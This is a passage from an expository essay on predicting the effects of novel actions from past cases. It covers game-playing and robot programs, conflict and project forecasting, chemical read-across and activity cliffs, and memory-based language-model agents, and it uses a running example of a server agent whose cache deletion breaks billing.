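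The program collected over 4,200 cases of 34 commands, an average of about 120 each. It then grouped the cases for each command by structure, merging similar ones into a generalization. If all the cases of a command form one group, as with irrigating land, the command has simple and predictable effects. If they form several groups, either the effects vary or the program is describing them badly. The cases of the research command, for example, split into groups that differed only in how many requirements and opportunities they listed.

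According to Forbus, the program can recognize a novel situation when it retrieves no similar case, or when it retrieves one whose inferences don't fit the situation. The second sign could help with rates-cache if the agent checks whether the billing service can recreate its files the way the old programs recreated theirs.

Surprise, by contrast, depends on the outcome. It is greatest when the program has many cases of an action, nearly all with the same result, and something else happens. In Freeciv, moving a unit is so common that the program quickly forms a confident model of it. But five different things can happen when a unit enters a hut, and the first few came as surprises. Likewise, an agent that had made forty harmless deletions would be most confident just before the deletion that caused the outage.

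Forbus's results show that a program can sort thousands of episodes into models of actions. He reports no figures for how often these models predict an outcome correctly, and he doesn't test them on a different game, so the results don't show how well the models work in unfamiliar situations.

### Predicting what other players will do

The same research group does have accuracy figures for another program, an analogical theory-of-mind model that uses past cases to infer what others intend. In *Analogical Reasoning for Intent Recognition and Action Prediction in Multi-Agent Systems*, Rabkina and Forbus tested it on a stag-hunt game in which three hunters move around a small grid containing two stags and two hares. One hunter can catch a hare, but catching a stag, which is worth more, takes at least two hunters.

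The researchers used nine scenarios, each three moves long. They tested the model on one scenario at a time, with the other eight in its memory. After each move, the model retrieved the most similar stored scenario and used it to infer who was cooperating and where everyone would go next. Its judgments about whether each pair of hunters was cooperating were 77 percent correct after one move, 81 percent after two and 96 percent after three, or 85 percent overall. Only 9 of the 27 pairs cooperated, so a model that always answered "not cooperating" would have scored 67 percent, only about ten points less than the model with stored cases scored after one move.

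Rabkina and Forbus compared these results with those of people and of a Bayesian model by Shum and colleagues, which calculates probabilities from an explicit account of how teams can form. People were the most accurate overall, followed by the analogical model. People tied with the analogical model after one move and with the Bayesian model after two. After three moves, people made no mistakes, and the analogical model was slightly more accurate than the Bayesian one. These comparisons are approximate because Rabkina and Forbus had to read the scores for people and the Bayesian model off published graphs.

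The model also predicted whether each hunter or stag would move towards another player or animal, move away from it or stay still. It was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. It did no worse when predicting two moves ahead than one. There were no comparable figures for people or the Bayesian model on this task.

The success came mostly from the cases, since the model had no built-in theory of cooperation. But the researchers helped by describing each scenario in terms of relations, such as "hunter A approaches hunter B", and the simple causal links between them, so two hunts in different corners of the grid could match. The test scenarios were also close to the stored ones. The layout and starting positions varied, but the rules, the grid size and the numbers of hunters and animals stayed the same.

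### Making new cases in a simulator

An agent with only one case can create more by varying it in a simulator. At Tufts University, Wilson, Krause and colleagues (2016), in *Analogical Generalization of Actions from Single Exemplars in a Robotic Architecture*, tried this with a two-armed robot that could pick up a medical kit by its handle and move it aside. The method has four stages:

1. The program varies the original scenario, changing one feature of the action (such as which arm to use) and two features of the object (such as its shape and width).
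2. A simulated robot attempts the action, and the program scores how far it achieved the goal. If the robot was supposed to move the object a meter but moved it half a meter, it gets partial credit.
3. The program compares the structure of the new scenario with its existing generalization and multiplies the similarity by the success score.
4. If the result is above a threshold, the new scenario joins the generalization. If it fits no existing generalization, it starts another.

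For example, a variation with a similarity of 0.9 and a success score of 0.5 gets a combined score of 0.45. With a threshold of 0.6, it would not join the generalization, even though it closely resembles the original.

After five simulations, which together took less than five minutes, the real robot used both arms to pick up a small plastic tub with no handle. The original one-armed action would have failed, so the tub was a better test of novelty than another medical kit in a different position would have been. But the researchers had chosen the five simulated scenarios with the tub in mind, and they had told the robot where it could grasp each object. The robot's success therefore depended on the simulator and on people who knew what the next object would be, as well as on the analogy.

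The researchers also gave the program 22 scenarios to sort. It put the 19 in which the robot lifted the object into one generalization and the three in which it pushed the object into another. This showed that the program could recognize different ways of reaching the same goal. The exercise didn't test prediction, because the researchers assumed that every scenario would succeed in simulation.

The method would need changes before it could predict side effects. The score measures only whether the action achieved its goal, and each simulated scene contained only a robot, a table and one object. A robot that learned to sweep the tub aside could get a perfect score even if the same movement would knock over a glass in a real kitchen. The equivalent mistake on a copy of the company's server would be to delete rates-cache and check that the disk had more space, but not whether billing still worked.

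### Combining parts of several cases

When no single case resembles a new situation, several may each match part of it. *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that combines such partial analogies to explain people's behavior. In its example, a customer is pumping gas when a stranger walks up, and the customer runs away. The system has no case of anybody fleeing from a stranger at a gas station, but it has cases of an ordinary visit to a gas station, a person running from an aggressive dog, an attack in a dark alley and a customer fleeing from a burning car.

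The system compares the new event with each old case in turn. It adds any resulting hypotheses to its description of the event, so later comparisons can build on them. The ordinary visit explains why the customer came to the gas station. The alley attack suggests that a stranger in a place where people don't normally socialize may be dangerous. The dog case then suggests that the customer ran from a danger to be safe. By this stage, the burning car case adds no hypotheses. The system goes through the memory again and stops when it finds no new hypotheses.

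The order in which the system compares cases with the new event affects its conclusions. If it starts with the burning car, it finds nothing in the new event to match the car, so it hypothesizes an unseen burning object and infers that the customer is running from it. Stacy and colleagues reduce this risk by starting with cases that have a richer structure and more in common with the new event. But a wrong hypothesis can still affect later comparisons, because the system treats it as part of the event's description.

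This was a single example, and the system explained the event after it had happened. Each old case matched part of the new event fairly closely, and only the combination was new. The researchers had also done the causal analysis themselves by writing an explanation into each old case, such as that the person ran because the dog was dangerous and they wanted to be safe. Stacy and colleagues leave checking which hypotheses are true to future work.

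The same approach might help the server agent predict the effect of clearing a program's cache and then restarting the program. One old case might show that clearing a cache removed files that a program had already loaded into memory, and another that a restart made a program read its files again. From both cases together, the agent could infer that the program might fail to start, which it couldn't infer from either case alone.

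### How far this answers the problem of novelty

Researchers in case-based reasoning have several replies to the objection that memory can't help with a novel action. One is that programs can adapt old cases. CHEF had no pasta recipe that dealt with duck fat, but it had stored the fat-removal step separately and could add it to a pasta recipe made for pork. However, somebody has to supply the rules for adaptation. CHEF had a table showing how to add each type of ingredient to each type of dish, and if the table had no entry for broccoli in a stir-fry, the program used the entry for vegetables. An agent that knows how to adapt one deletion to another has no such rule for deduplication.

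A second reply is case-base maintenance, which means revising the stored cases and how a program retrieves them. For example, the Companion's cases of the research command formed separate groups only because of how the program described them, and Forbus suggests that better descriptions would remove the distinction. Maintenance can likewise correct an agent that groups past deletions by size instead of by what depended on the deleted item, but it can't supply a case of something nobody has done or described.

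The third reply is that a program can store each new failure and anticipate it the next time. CHEF is good evidence for this in cases where the program can explain the failure, and the Companion shows that a program can collect cases from other people's actions as well as its own. A company could give its agent records of other companies' outages, so the agent would avoid some failures without having to cause them first.

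But covering even a limited domain may take a great many cases. Rabkina and Forbus cite a program by Kerkez and Cox that recognizes other agents' plans and stores new cases as it observes them. In one domain, it could make predictions for 60 percent of planning steps after observing roughly 2,000, for 90 percent after 20,000, and for 95 percent only after another 20,000. If harmful side effects mostly occur in unusual situations, many of them will be among the few percent of steps for which the program still can't make predictions.

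## Forecasting by analogy in conflicts, projects and toxicology

People use similar cases to predict how conflicts will end, what large projects will cost and which chemicals are toxic. In all three fields, researchers have compared these forecasts with what happened.

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, illustrate the danger of relying on a single case. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, it relied on the record of Milford Haven, a Welsh port that it considered the most comparable site. The researchers Stewart and Leschine objected that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996, the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. Milford Haven may well have been the right case to use, but the agency drew the wrong inference from it,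 because a few years without a major spill are weak evidence about rare accidents.

### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong suspected that people who forecast by analogy usually find one case that supports their view and then stop looking. Their procedure, structured analogies, makes people search further and leaves the final forecast to a rule:

1. An administrator writes a short description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes where feasible.
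2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without worrying yet about how similar they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes.
5. The administrator applies a fixed rule, such as forecasting the outcome of the analogy with the highest rating.

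They tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so that the experts wouldn't recognize them. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) later identified one as a takeover battle from 2001. CenturyTel, a regional telephone company, had offered to sell its mobile business to Alltel, a larger company. Alltel declined and made a hostile bid for all of CenturyTel.

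One expert thought of three analogies, rating a bank takeover 8 for similarity, a merger of government agencies 4 and a merger of two facilities 3. The expert matched the bank takeover, the highest-rated case, to the outcome "Alltel succeeds at about its original price", so that was the forecast. Alltel actually bought only the mobile business, the outcome the expert had matched to the facility merger. The expert had recalled a case with the right outcome but misjudged its relevance.

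Over the eight conflicts, forecasts made with structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for experts using unaided judgment and 28 percent for picking outcomes at random. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), undergraduates scored 29 percent on the same conflicts, so expertise by itself added very little accuracy. The unaided experts were also right less often when they were confident, in 28 percent of their high-confidence forecasts compared with 41 percent of their low-confidence ones.

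Knowing specific similar cases helped experts more than general experience did. Experts who could think of no analogy were right 34 percent of the time, those with one analogy 38 percent, and those with two or more 56 percent. Accuracy was 60 percent when an expert had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one, and 39 percent otherwise. Experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with fewer.

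The fixed rule would also have helped in the 22 cases where experts made forecasts that contradicted their own analogies. Only 25 percent of those forecasts were right, compared with 45 percent if the rule had been applied to the same experts' analogies. Green and Armstrong also pooled all 210 analogies and added up the similarity ratings behind each outcome, much as case-based decision theory does. Accuracy fell to 39 percent, so in these conflicts using the closest case worked better than combining all the cases.

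These results come from only eight conflicts. The 60 percent figure is based on 23 forecasts, or about three per conflict, so a few different answers would change it considerably. Green and Armstrong recruited experts by emailing mailing lists, so the experts selected themselves. They also did not assign the experts to methods at random, and they counted those who couldn't think of an analogy as users of unaided judgment. Perhaps people who can recall two good analogies are more knowledgeable or careful, and would have forecast better by any method. There are only 22 contradictory forecasts, but they are some evidence against this because they compare two ways of using the same experts' knowledge.

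The server agent's forty past deletions are nearly identical, whereas an expert who recalls a bank takeover and a facility merger has two cases that differ in ways that might matter. The agent would still be an ideal expert on rates-cache by Green and Armstrong's criteria, because it has many analogies and all of them come from direct experience.

### Role play without a past case

Green also tested simulated interaction on the same eight conflicts. In this method, students take the roles of the parties, read a description of the situation and act out what happens next. Their decision is the forecast, and nobody has to recall a similar conflict.

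The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for each method. The figures for experts and structured analogies come from Green and Armstrong, and those for role play from Green.

| What forecasters had to predict | Chance | Experts' unaided judgment | Structured analogies | Role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a sit-in by artists would end | 17 | 10 | 27 | 29 |
| Whether football players would strike, and for how long | 25 | 18 | 57 | 60 |
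| Whether a supermarket chain would accept a new way of selling appliances | 33 | 38 | 50 | 75 |
| How Alltel's bid for CenturyTel would end | 25 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| How many new plants a manufacturer would commission | 33 | 36 | 38 | 59 |
| What mediation over an employee's downgraded job would produce | 25 | 31 | 36 | 60 |
| Whether Syria would release more water to Iraq or face an attack on its dam | 33 | 50 | 92 | 90 |
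| How nurses' pay talks would end | 33 | 73 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 | 62 |

Role play beat structured analogies in seven of the eight conflicts and came within two points in the other. The most common result of several role plays was the right answer for seven conflicts. Game theorists, whom Green also asked for forecasts, were right 31 percent of the time, no more often than students using their unaided judgment. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, students, police educators and others had expected game theorists to be right about 50 percent of the time and role play about 40 percent.

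Green and Armstrong argue that unaided judgment does poorly because the parties to a conflict react to each other many times, which is too complicated to think through. Role players avoid this problem by acting out the reactions. The method probably works because students respond to threats and offers much as executives do, even though they have never run a telephone company.

Role play takes many people. In the doctoral thesis *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green, 2003), 492 participants produced 105 forecasts, nearly five people per forecast. Role play was tested on the same eight conflicts, so its success is not independent evidence that the results would hold elsewhere.

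Forecasters using any of these methods also had help that someone predicting side effects usually lacks. They chose from a list of three to six outcomes, which Green compiled after the conflict was over in most cases, so they didn't have to think of the actual outcome themselves. In the server example, an agent choosing between "billing stops" and "nothing happens" would already know that billing might stop.

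### Reference classes

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team designing a course for Israeli high schools. As Green and Armstrong retell the story, he asked each member how long the team would take to prepare a proposal, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one member, who had long experience of such work, to think of similar projects. He recalled that about 40 percent of those teams had given up, and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The project took eight years. The experienced member had known of the relevant cases but hadn't thought of them when he made his own estimate.

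Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished the "inside view", an estimate based on the details of the plan, from the "outside view", an estimate based on the record of similar ventures. Reference-class forecasting is a method for taking the outside view. Flyvbjerg writes in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005 and told planners never to rely solely on conventional techniques. Britain was the first European country to make the method mandatory for new government transport projects.

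Suppose a planner estimates that a new railway will cost $1 billion. To adjust her estimate, she works out how far completed rail projects exceeded their original estimates. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles, cites Bent Flyvbjerg's figures for such projects. Based on these figures, she would need to add 40 percent, for a budget of $1.4 billion, to have an even chance of staying within it. To reduce the chance of an overrun to 10 percent, she would need to add 68 percent, for a budget of $1.68 billion.

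Structured analogies, as Green and Armstrong used them, rely on the one closest case, whereas this method uses the whole spread of outcomes. The planner also doesn't have to identify what will go wrong. If past railways ran into unstable ground, strikes and late design changes, the record includes the resulting costs, even though their planners hadn't expected them. Critics in the review object that past projects can reveal known risks but not "unknown unknowns". This seems too strong, since the data include events that surprised earlier planners, but the critics are right about any kind of event that has never affected a project in the class.

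Most of the evidence is favorable. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method improved cost forecasts, especially before the design stage, though regression did better once planners had detailed estimates. But a long study of a Danish megaproject found no improvement, and Iceland's road authority had little to gain because its existing forecasts were already good. Cantarelli and colleagues add that studies comparing different versions of the method often rest on only a few projects.

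How well reference-class forecasting works depends on how similar the class is to the project. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four classes for one construction project, ranging from construction in general to the finishing of offices. The method beat two standard methods only when the class was similar enough. Servranckx and colleagues studied 52 projects and found that matching on more properties made forecasts more accurate but left fewer projects in each class, which made the results less reliable. For instance, someone planning a road tunnel under the sea might have to choose between 500 road projects, most of which are more like each other than like her tunnel, and six undersea tunnels. Six projects are too few to estimate the cost that only one in ten would exceed.

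When a project has no precedent, the planner has to define "similar" more broadly. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so Brown, Lux and Cowan, whose work the review describes, propose comparing it with other projects that were just as new and complex. A planner can use these projects to roughly estimate how much pioneering projects tend to overrun, but not to predict whether the magnets or the fuel system will cause the overrun. The proposal remains untested because there is no finished plant whose cost can be compared with the forecast.

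Flyvbjerg has argued that the outside view has its greatest advantage in nonroutine projects, by which he means projects that managers in a particular place or organization have never attempted. Others may have built dozens of them, so people who think their project has no precedent may not have searched widely enough. Harvard Business Review (2025) reports, based on research on more than 1,300 information technology projects, that managers often overlook such precedents. How unusual managers thought a project was did not correlate with how unusual it actually was, but the projects they considered unique tended to perform worse.

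The server agent could use the same approach for deduplication. It has no record of switching deduplication on, but the company might have records of 60 occasions when somebody first used an unfamiliar storage feature on a working server. If three of them caused an outage, the estimated risk is 5 percent. With the earlier values of −100 for an outage and +2 for a success, the agent would hold back.

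The drawback is that it would avoid every unfamiliar storage feature, because they all belong to the same class. Similarly, a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that reference-class forecasts would have prevented some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building.

### Reading across from one chemical to another

Toxicologists predict whether a chemical is harmful by comparing it with similar chemicals that have already been tested, a method called read-across. A company registering a new solvent, for example, might find a close relative that has been tested for skin irritation, argue that the differences between the two don't matter, and use the relative's result. In *Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data Enables Read-Across Structure Activity Relationships (RASAR)*, Luechtefeld, Marsh and colleagues (2018) report that read-across had become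 the main source of data other than animal tests under REACH, the European Union's system for registering chemicals. But experts traditionally judged each case individually, which made it hard to measure how often they were right.

Luechtefeld and colleagues automated the method to test it on thousands of chemicals. They described each molecule by 881 yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a certain number of rings. The similarity of two molecules is the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If each has 100 features and they share 90, the similarity is 90 ÷ 110, or about 0.82. Chemists call this structural similarity, but it is closer to what analogy research calls surface similarity, because it compares the parts of the molecules and not what they do in the body.

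The simpler of their two models estimates a chemical's probability of harm using only its similarity to the nearest toxic chemical and its similarity to the nearest harmless one. For skin sensitization (causing an allergy), the model classified a chemical as harmless if this probability was below 43 percent and as toxic if it was above 50 percent, and made no prediction in between.

A model's applicability domain is the set of chemicals for which it will make a prediction. Here, the domain covered 85 percent of the chemicals. Within it, the model correctly classified 80 percent of the chemicals that cause allergies but only 50 percent of those that don't. Across nine kinds of hazard, the model covered 73 to 88 percent of chemicals and identified 74 to 81 percent of the toxic ones.

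A simpler way to set the domain is to require a minimum similarity. In earlier work, the group predicted skin sensitization by copying the result of the most similar chemical, but only when it was similar enough. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on toxic and harmless chemicals, was 80 to 92 percent. Lowering the required similarity covered more chemicals but reduced accuracy. This is clearer evidence about how similarity affects accuracy than the studies of conflicts and projects, because the researchers could measure the similarity of every pair in the same way.

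The second model in the 2018 study made a prediction for every chemical. It used 222 pieces of information about each one, including similarities to chemicals with other kinds of hazard, and reached a balanced accuracy of 82 to 95 percent. *Predicting toxicity of chemicals*, an account of this work, reports that for the six most common animal tests, the model had a balanced accuracy of 87 percent, compared with 81 percent for a second animal test of the same substance. The model identified 89 percent of toxic substances, while the second animal test identified 69 percent.

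These figures probably overstate how well the model would do on a truly new chemical. The researchers tested it on a random fifth of the chemicals at a time, so many of those had close relatives in the other four-fifths. The model could also use a chemical's known hazards to predict others, such as using skin irritation to predict eye irritation, but a newly invented substance has no such record. Some of the official classifications used as the right answers were also based partly on read-across.

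The study shows that a small memory can cover a large set of cases. With 1,387 classified chemicals, Luechtefeld and colleagues could find a neighbor at least 70 percent similar for substances throughout a European inventory of about 33,000. Commercial chemicals are clustered, so this took far fewer known cases than an agent that asks for help would need in the worst case. But a neighbor that is 70 percent similar doesn't necessarily have the same effect.

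### Activity cliffs

Sodium acetate, a food additive, kills half the rats that swallow it at a dose of about 3.5 grams per kilogram of body weight. Replacing one of its hydrogen atoms with fluorine gives sodium fluoroacetate, a poison used against rodents and other pests, which has the same effect at about 3 milligrams per kilogram or less. That makes it more than a thousand times as toxic. The body turns fluoroacetate into a compound that blocks the process by which cells obtain energy.

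Chemists call a pair of very similar molecules with very different effects an activity cliff. In drug research, the effect is usually how strongly each molecule binds to the same target in the body. Chemists have no agreed standard for "very similar". MoleculeACE, a collection of 30 datasets that *GraphCliff* (2025) uses, requires a score above 0.9 on at least one measure of similarity and at least a tenfold difference in potency. *Activity Cliff Prediction* (2023) instead uses pairs that differ at a single site, as acetate and fluoroacetate do.

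Cliffs violate the assumption of local generalization, that similar situations carry similar risks. An applicability domain that depends only on distance doesn't help, because the misleading neighbor is very close. *Investigating Graph Neural Networks and Classical Feature-Extraction Techniques* (2024) describes earlier studies in which many kinds of model were significantly less accurate when tested only on compounds that form many cliffs.

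Standard tests can hide the problem. In *When Molecular Similarity Works*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a random split often puts both members of a cliff in the training data, where a model can learn each one's value separately. Their own split tends to put one member in the training data and the other in the test data. On three quantum-chemical properties, five recent models made errors at least 15 percent larger for the molecules most affected by cliffs than for those least affected. More than 80 percent of the test molecules had a training molecule with a similarity above 0.5, so a lack of similar training examples doesn't explain the errors.

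That result is weaker evidence about nearly identical molecules than it appears. The pairs that Hu and colleagues counted as cliffs had an average similarity of about 0.04 to 0.11, depending on severity, far below the 0.9 that MoleculeACE requires. Their scoring method gave so much weight to large differences in the property that many dissimilar pairs qualified.

They also tried to reduce the errors by penalizing a model more heavily during training for mistakes on molecules whose neighbors have very different values. For lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a substance dissolves in fat, this narrowed the gap between the two groups of molecules by up to 30 percent and reduced the overall error by 9.7 percent. The heavier penalty requires measurements from both sides of a cliff, so it doesn't apply where chemists have measured only one side.

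Another remedy is to compare what chemicals do as well as how they are built. *Mechanistic read-across comes of age* describes early work in which chemicals grouped by their effects in laboratory tests, such as which genes they switch on, often had more consistent toxicity than chemicals grouped by structure alone. A test of how cells obtain energy could distinguish fluoroacetate from acetate despite their very similar structures. This requires a new experiment, but it can be done on cells in a dish instead of a living animal.

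Deleting rates-cache is the server equivalent of an activity cliff. An agent might be able to notice some cliffs by using the approach in Luechtefeld and colleagues' simpler model. When a chemical is very similar to both a toxic and a harmless chemical, that model can give it an intermediate probability and withhold a prediction. Likewise, an agent could stop and ask if its memory held a harmless deletion at similarity 0.95 and a disastrous one at 0.93. It would get no such warning if all the close cases were harmless.

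## Language-model agents that act on retrieved past cases

Luechtefeld and colleagues' program compared molecules on a fixed list of 881 features. AI agents built on language models usually compare cases by their wording instead. Suppose somebody asks the server agent to "free 50 GB on the billing server". With a typical case memory, it takes these steps:

1. A program called a text encoder turns the request into a long list of numbers, its embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
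2. The agent compares this embedding with those of past requests and fetches the nearest records, usually between one and five.
3. It adds the records to its prompt, the text that the language model reads before it answers.
4. The model plans and acts, using the old records as examples.
5. The agent stores the request, what it did and how it turned out.

The agent searches its memory before choosing an action, so it finds past cases with similar requests, which may have led to different actions. Suppose it once deleted a shared directory while retiring an old reporting service, and broke a program that depended on the directory. It needs that record before it deletes rates-cache to free 50 GB, but the search may miss it because "free 50 GB" has little in common with the earlier request, "retire the reporting service".

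*Learning How to Remember* (2026) observes that retrieved experience is often only superficially similar to the present task, and can mislead an agent when the task or environment changes. According to *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), most agents act on what they retrieve without testing whether its assumptions still hold. Agents could check those assumptions with tests like the ones Simoudis and Miller attached to stored cases.

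### Memento

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, gave this procedure a formal description. Each case consists of a task, the plan the agent followed and a reward, which is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. The chance that the agent takes action a in situation s with memory M is:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c), summed over the cases c in M.

Here μ is the chance of retrieving case c, and p is the chance that the language model takes action a after reading it. Suppose the server agent retrieves a harmless cache deletion 90 percent of the time and the story of the elevator's phone line 10 percent of the time. If the model deletes rates-cache 95 percent of the time after reading the first and 20 percent after reading the second, the overall chance of deletion is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875, or 87.5 percent. A better model would delete rates-cache less often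 after reading the harmless case, and better retrieval would return that case less often.

In the simpler version of Memento, the agent retrieves the cases with embeddings nearest to the current task's. In the other version, a small neural network learns which cases to retrieve. It estimates the chance that a case will help with a task, based on whether earlier tasks succeeded when the agent used that case.

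Memento answered factual questions by searching the web. On seven sets of questions, giving it four past cases raised its average F1 score, which measures overlap with the right answer, from 59.9 to 64.5. Giving it 32 cases brought no further gain. Zhou and colleagues also filled the memory with cases from four of the sets and tested the agent on the other three, where the cases improved its results by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that cases help with new questions, even ones that differ in style from those in memory. But the experiment didn't involve novel actions, because the agent was still searching, reading and writing answers.

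The gain also shrank with practice. After five rounds on the same questions, the agent with learned retrieval scored 85.4 percent, compared with 84.5 percent for the agent without a case memory.

Newer models may have less to gain from old cases. *XferAgent* (2026) tested ways of passing experience from one agent to another, partly on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the underlying model, an agent without memory got 48.2 percent right. The paper's method reached 52.2 percent, but every other memory method tested scored lower than the agent without memory.

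### Following experience

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, examined what happens as a memory grows. They used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The first wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records and retrieved four past cases for each question. The second predicted the path a self-driving car should take and retrieved one case. The third identified attacks on a network of connected devices and retrieved three. Each agent started with 100 or 180 cases, then worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks under one of four rules for adding new cases:

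| What the agent stored | Health records, % correct | Driving, % successful | Network attacks, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Results that a language model approved | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Results that matched the right answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

The last rule, the strict one, stands in for a careful human reviewer. It more than doubled the health-records agent's accuracy and left it with 1,012 stored cases. Storing everything left the agent with 2,411 cases and made it perform worse than if it had learned nothing.

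Xiong and colleagues explain these results by what they call the experience-following property. When a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output too. This correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents were copying, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. A further experiment with the driving agent shows more convincingly that the stored outputs affected what it did. When the researchers kept the retrieved tasks the same but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones, the agent immediately did better.

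This makes errors spread. An agent that retrieves a bad result tends to repeat the mistake, and if it stores the new result, it can repeat the mistake in later tasks too. For the driving agent, the gap between the ordinary memory and the corrected one widened over time when the agent stored everything or a language model chose what to keep, but closed under the strict rule.

An accurate record can also be a bad example. Xiong and colleagues use the term "misaligned experience replay" for cases that look similar to the current task but lead to outputs unlike the stored one. To remove such cases, they tracked how tasks turned out after the agent retrieved each case, and deleted cases whose average result was poor. With the strict reviewer, this raised the health-records agent's score from 38.9 to 42.7 percent and the network agent's from 63.3 to 67.7 percent. With a language model as the reviewer,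 the network agent's score fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, probably because the reviewer discarded useful cases.

On the server, forty harmless deletions would pass any review, and each would have an excellent record as an example. Experience-following would also be strongest for a task like deleting rates-cache, because it so closely resembles those earlier deletions. Even a model that knows programs fail without their input files might not apply that knowledge when it has such a clear precedent.

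To test the effect of distribution shift, the researchers sorted the health-records and driving tasks into three clusters by similarity and gave the agents one cluster after another. The agents generally performed about as well as they had with the tasks in their original order. But all the clusters came from the same dataset, and the agents could start storing cases from a new cluster as soon as they reached it. The test therefore covers what Schack calls problem-distribution drift, with a reliable reviewer available, but not actions without precedent.

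### Lessons that come back after deletion

Many agents also store general lessons drawn from their cases, such as "cache directories are safe to delete". Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) argue in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that a faulty lesson can return after it is deleted. An agent that follows the lesson deletes more caches and records the results. If an engineer later removes the lesson, the agent can infer it again from the remaining records. The researchers call this error reproduction.

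Their remedy is to store only what happened. For each new task, the agent can draw lessons from the relevant records, but it discards them when the task is over. They tested this with three open-weight models on three sets of simulated tasks: household chores, online shopping and school science. Averaged over the nine combinations, success rates were:

- 59.9 percent for agents that discarded their lessons
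- 53.5 percent for agents that reused past records directly
- 49.0 percent for agents that stored only lessons
- 49.3 percent for agents that stored both.

All four did better than a standard agent without memory, which averaged about 41 percent. In a more direct comparison, Llama-4-Scout succeeded at 54.7 percent of household tasks when it discarded its lessons and 26.7 percent when it kept them. The difference was much smaller for a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, which succeeded at 96.0 and 92.7 percent.

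These results show that stored lessons can do harm, but there is weaker evidence that bad lessons lead to more bad lessons. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as suspect if agents did noticeably worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most settings they examined, lessons drawn from experience with a suspect lesson were more likely to be suspect too. As they acknowledge, this is only an association. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern, since agents would do badly on them whatever lessons they retrieved.

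The researchers also measured the immediate effect of a lesson by writing correct and incorrect versions of the same skills. On 30 tasks, an agent succeeded 23 percent of the time with no skills, 40 percent with the correct ones and 20 percent with the incorrect ones. The drop from 23 to 20 percent is about one task, which could easily be chance.

### Training an agent to use its memory

The agents described so far used models that had not been trained to use retrieved cases. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) compared such agents with trained ones. They divided simulated household chores into easy and hard types and trained only on the easy ones. For example, an agent that had learned to clean objects might be tested on heating one.

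Before any training, the small model Ministral 3-8B completed none of the hard chores without memory. The researchers then gave it four demonstrations per chore, retrieved from different memories. Some agents searched their memory once at the start, and others searched again before every action.

| Demonstrations in memory | Hard chores completed, one search | Hard chores completed, search at every step |
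|---|---|---|
| Easy chores only | 7.1% | 9.3% |
| Hard chores only | 62.8% | 65.6% |
| Both | 65.0% | 55.7% |

These results nearly separate the three points of failure. With only easy chores in memory, the agent usually had no suitable case and failed more than 90 percent of the time. With both kinds in memory, it had all the suitable cases, but searching at every step sometimes retrieved the wrong ones, which probably explains why the success rate dropped from 65.6 to 55.7 percent. Even with only suitable demonstrations in memory, the agent failed about a third of the time, so it must often have used them poorly.

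Training addressed that last problem. With two demonstrations of the right kind, the untrained model completed 47.5 percent of the hard chores. It completed 67.2 percent after training on easy chores without retrieved cases, and 88.5 percent after training on the same chores with retrieved cases in the prompt. Results on the school science tasks showed the same pattern but were lower, and one of the four models tested gained nothing there.

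Ferraz and colleagues describe the hard chores as outside the training distribution. This is true for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But the agent's memory contained expert demonstrations of the same types of chore, so the chores were not novel to the agent as a whole.

The researchers therefore also tested the trained agent with worse memories. On household chores, it still did better than the other versions when its memory held only demonstrations of easy chores, or only five demonstrations of each type of hard chore. It even benefited from a record of its own first attempt, though all 61 first attempts had failed. With an empty memory, it lost its advantage over the agent trained without retrieval. On the science tasks, it did worse when given its own failed attempts. Learning from a failed attempt also requires a second try from the same starting point. The simulator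 allowed this, but an agent working on the only copy of the tax tables couldn't start over.

Asking a model to improve the memories it retrieves, without training it to do so, seems less effective. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) tested this with coding agents that used memories from other kinds of programming work. In one version, the model picked the three memories it judged most helpful out of 20, and in another it rewrote them to suit the task. Both did worse than taking the memories with the nearest embeddings, perhaps because it is hard to tell at the start what a long task will require. *MemHarness* (2026) trained a model to criticize and rewrite its memories before each step. On simulated chores and shopping, this model clearly outperformed agents that used their memories word for word, including on unfamiliar tasks.

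### Replaying cases from the weights

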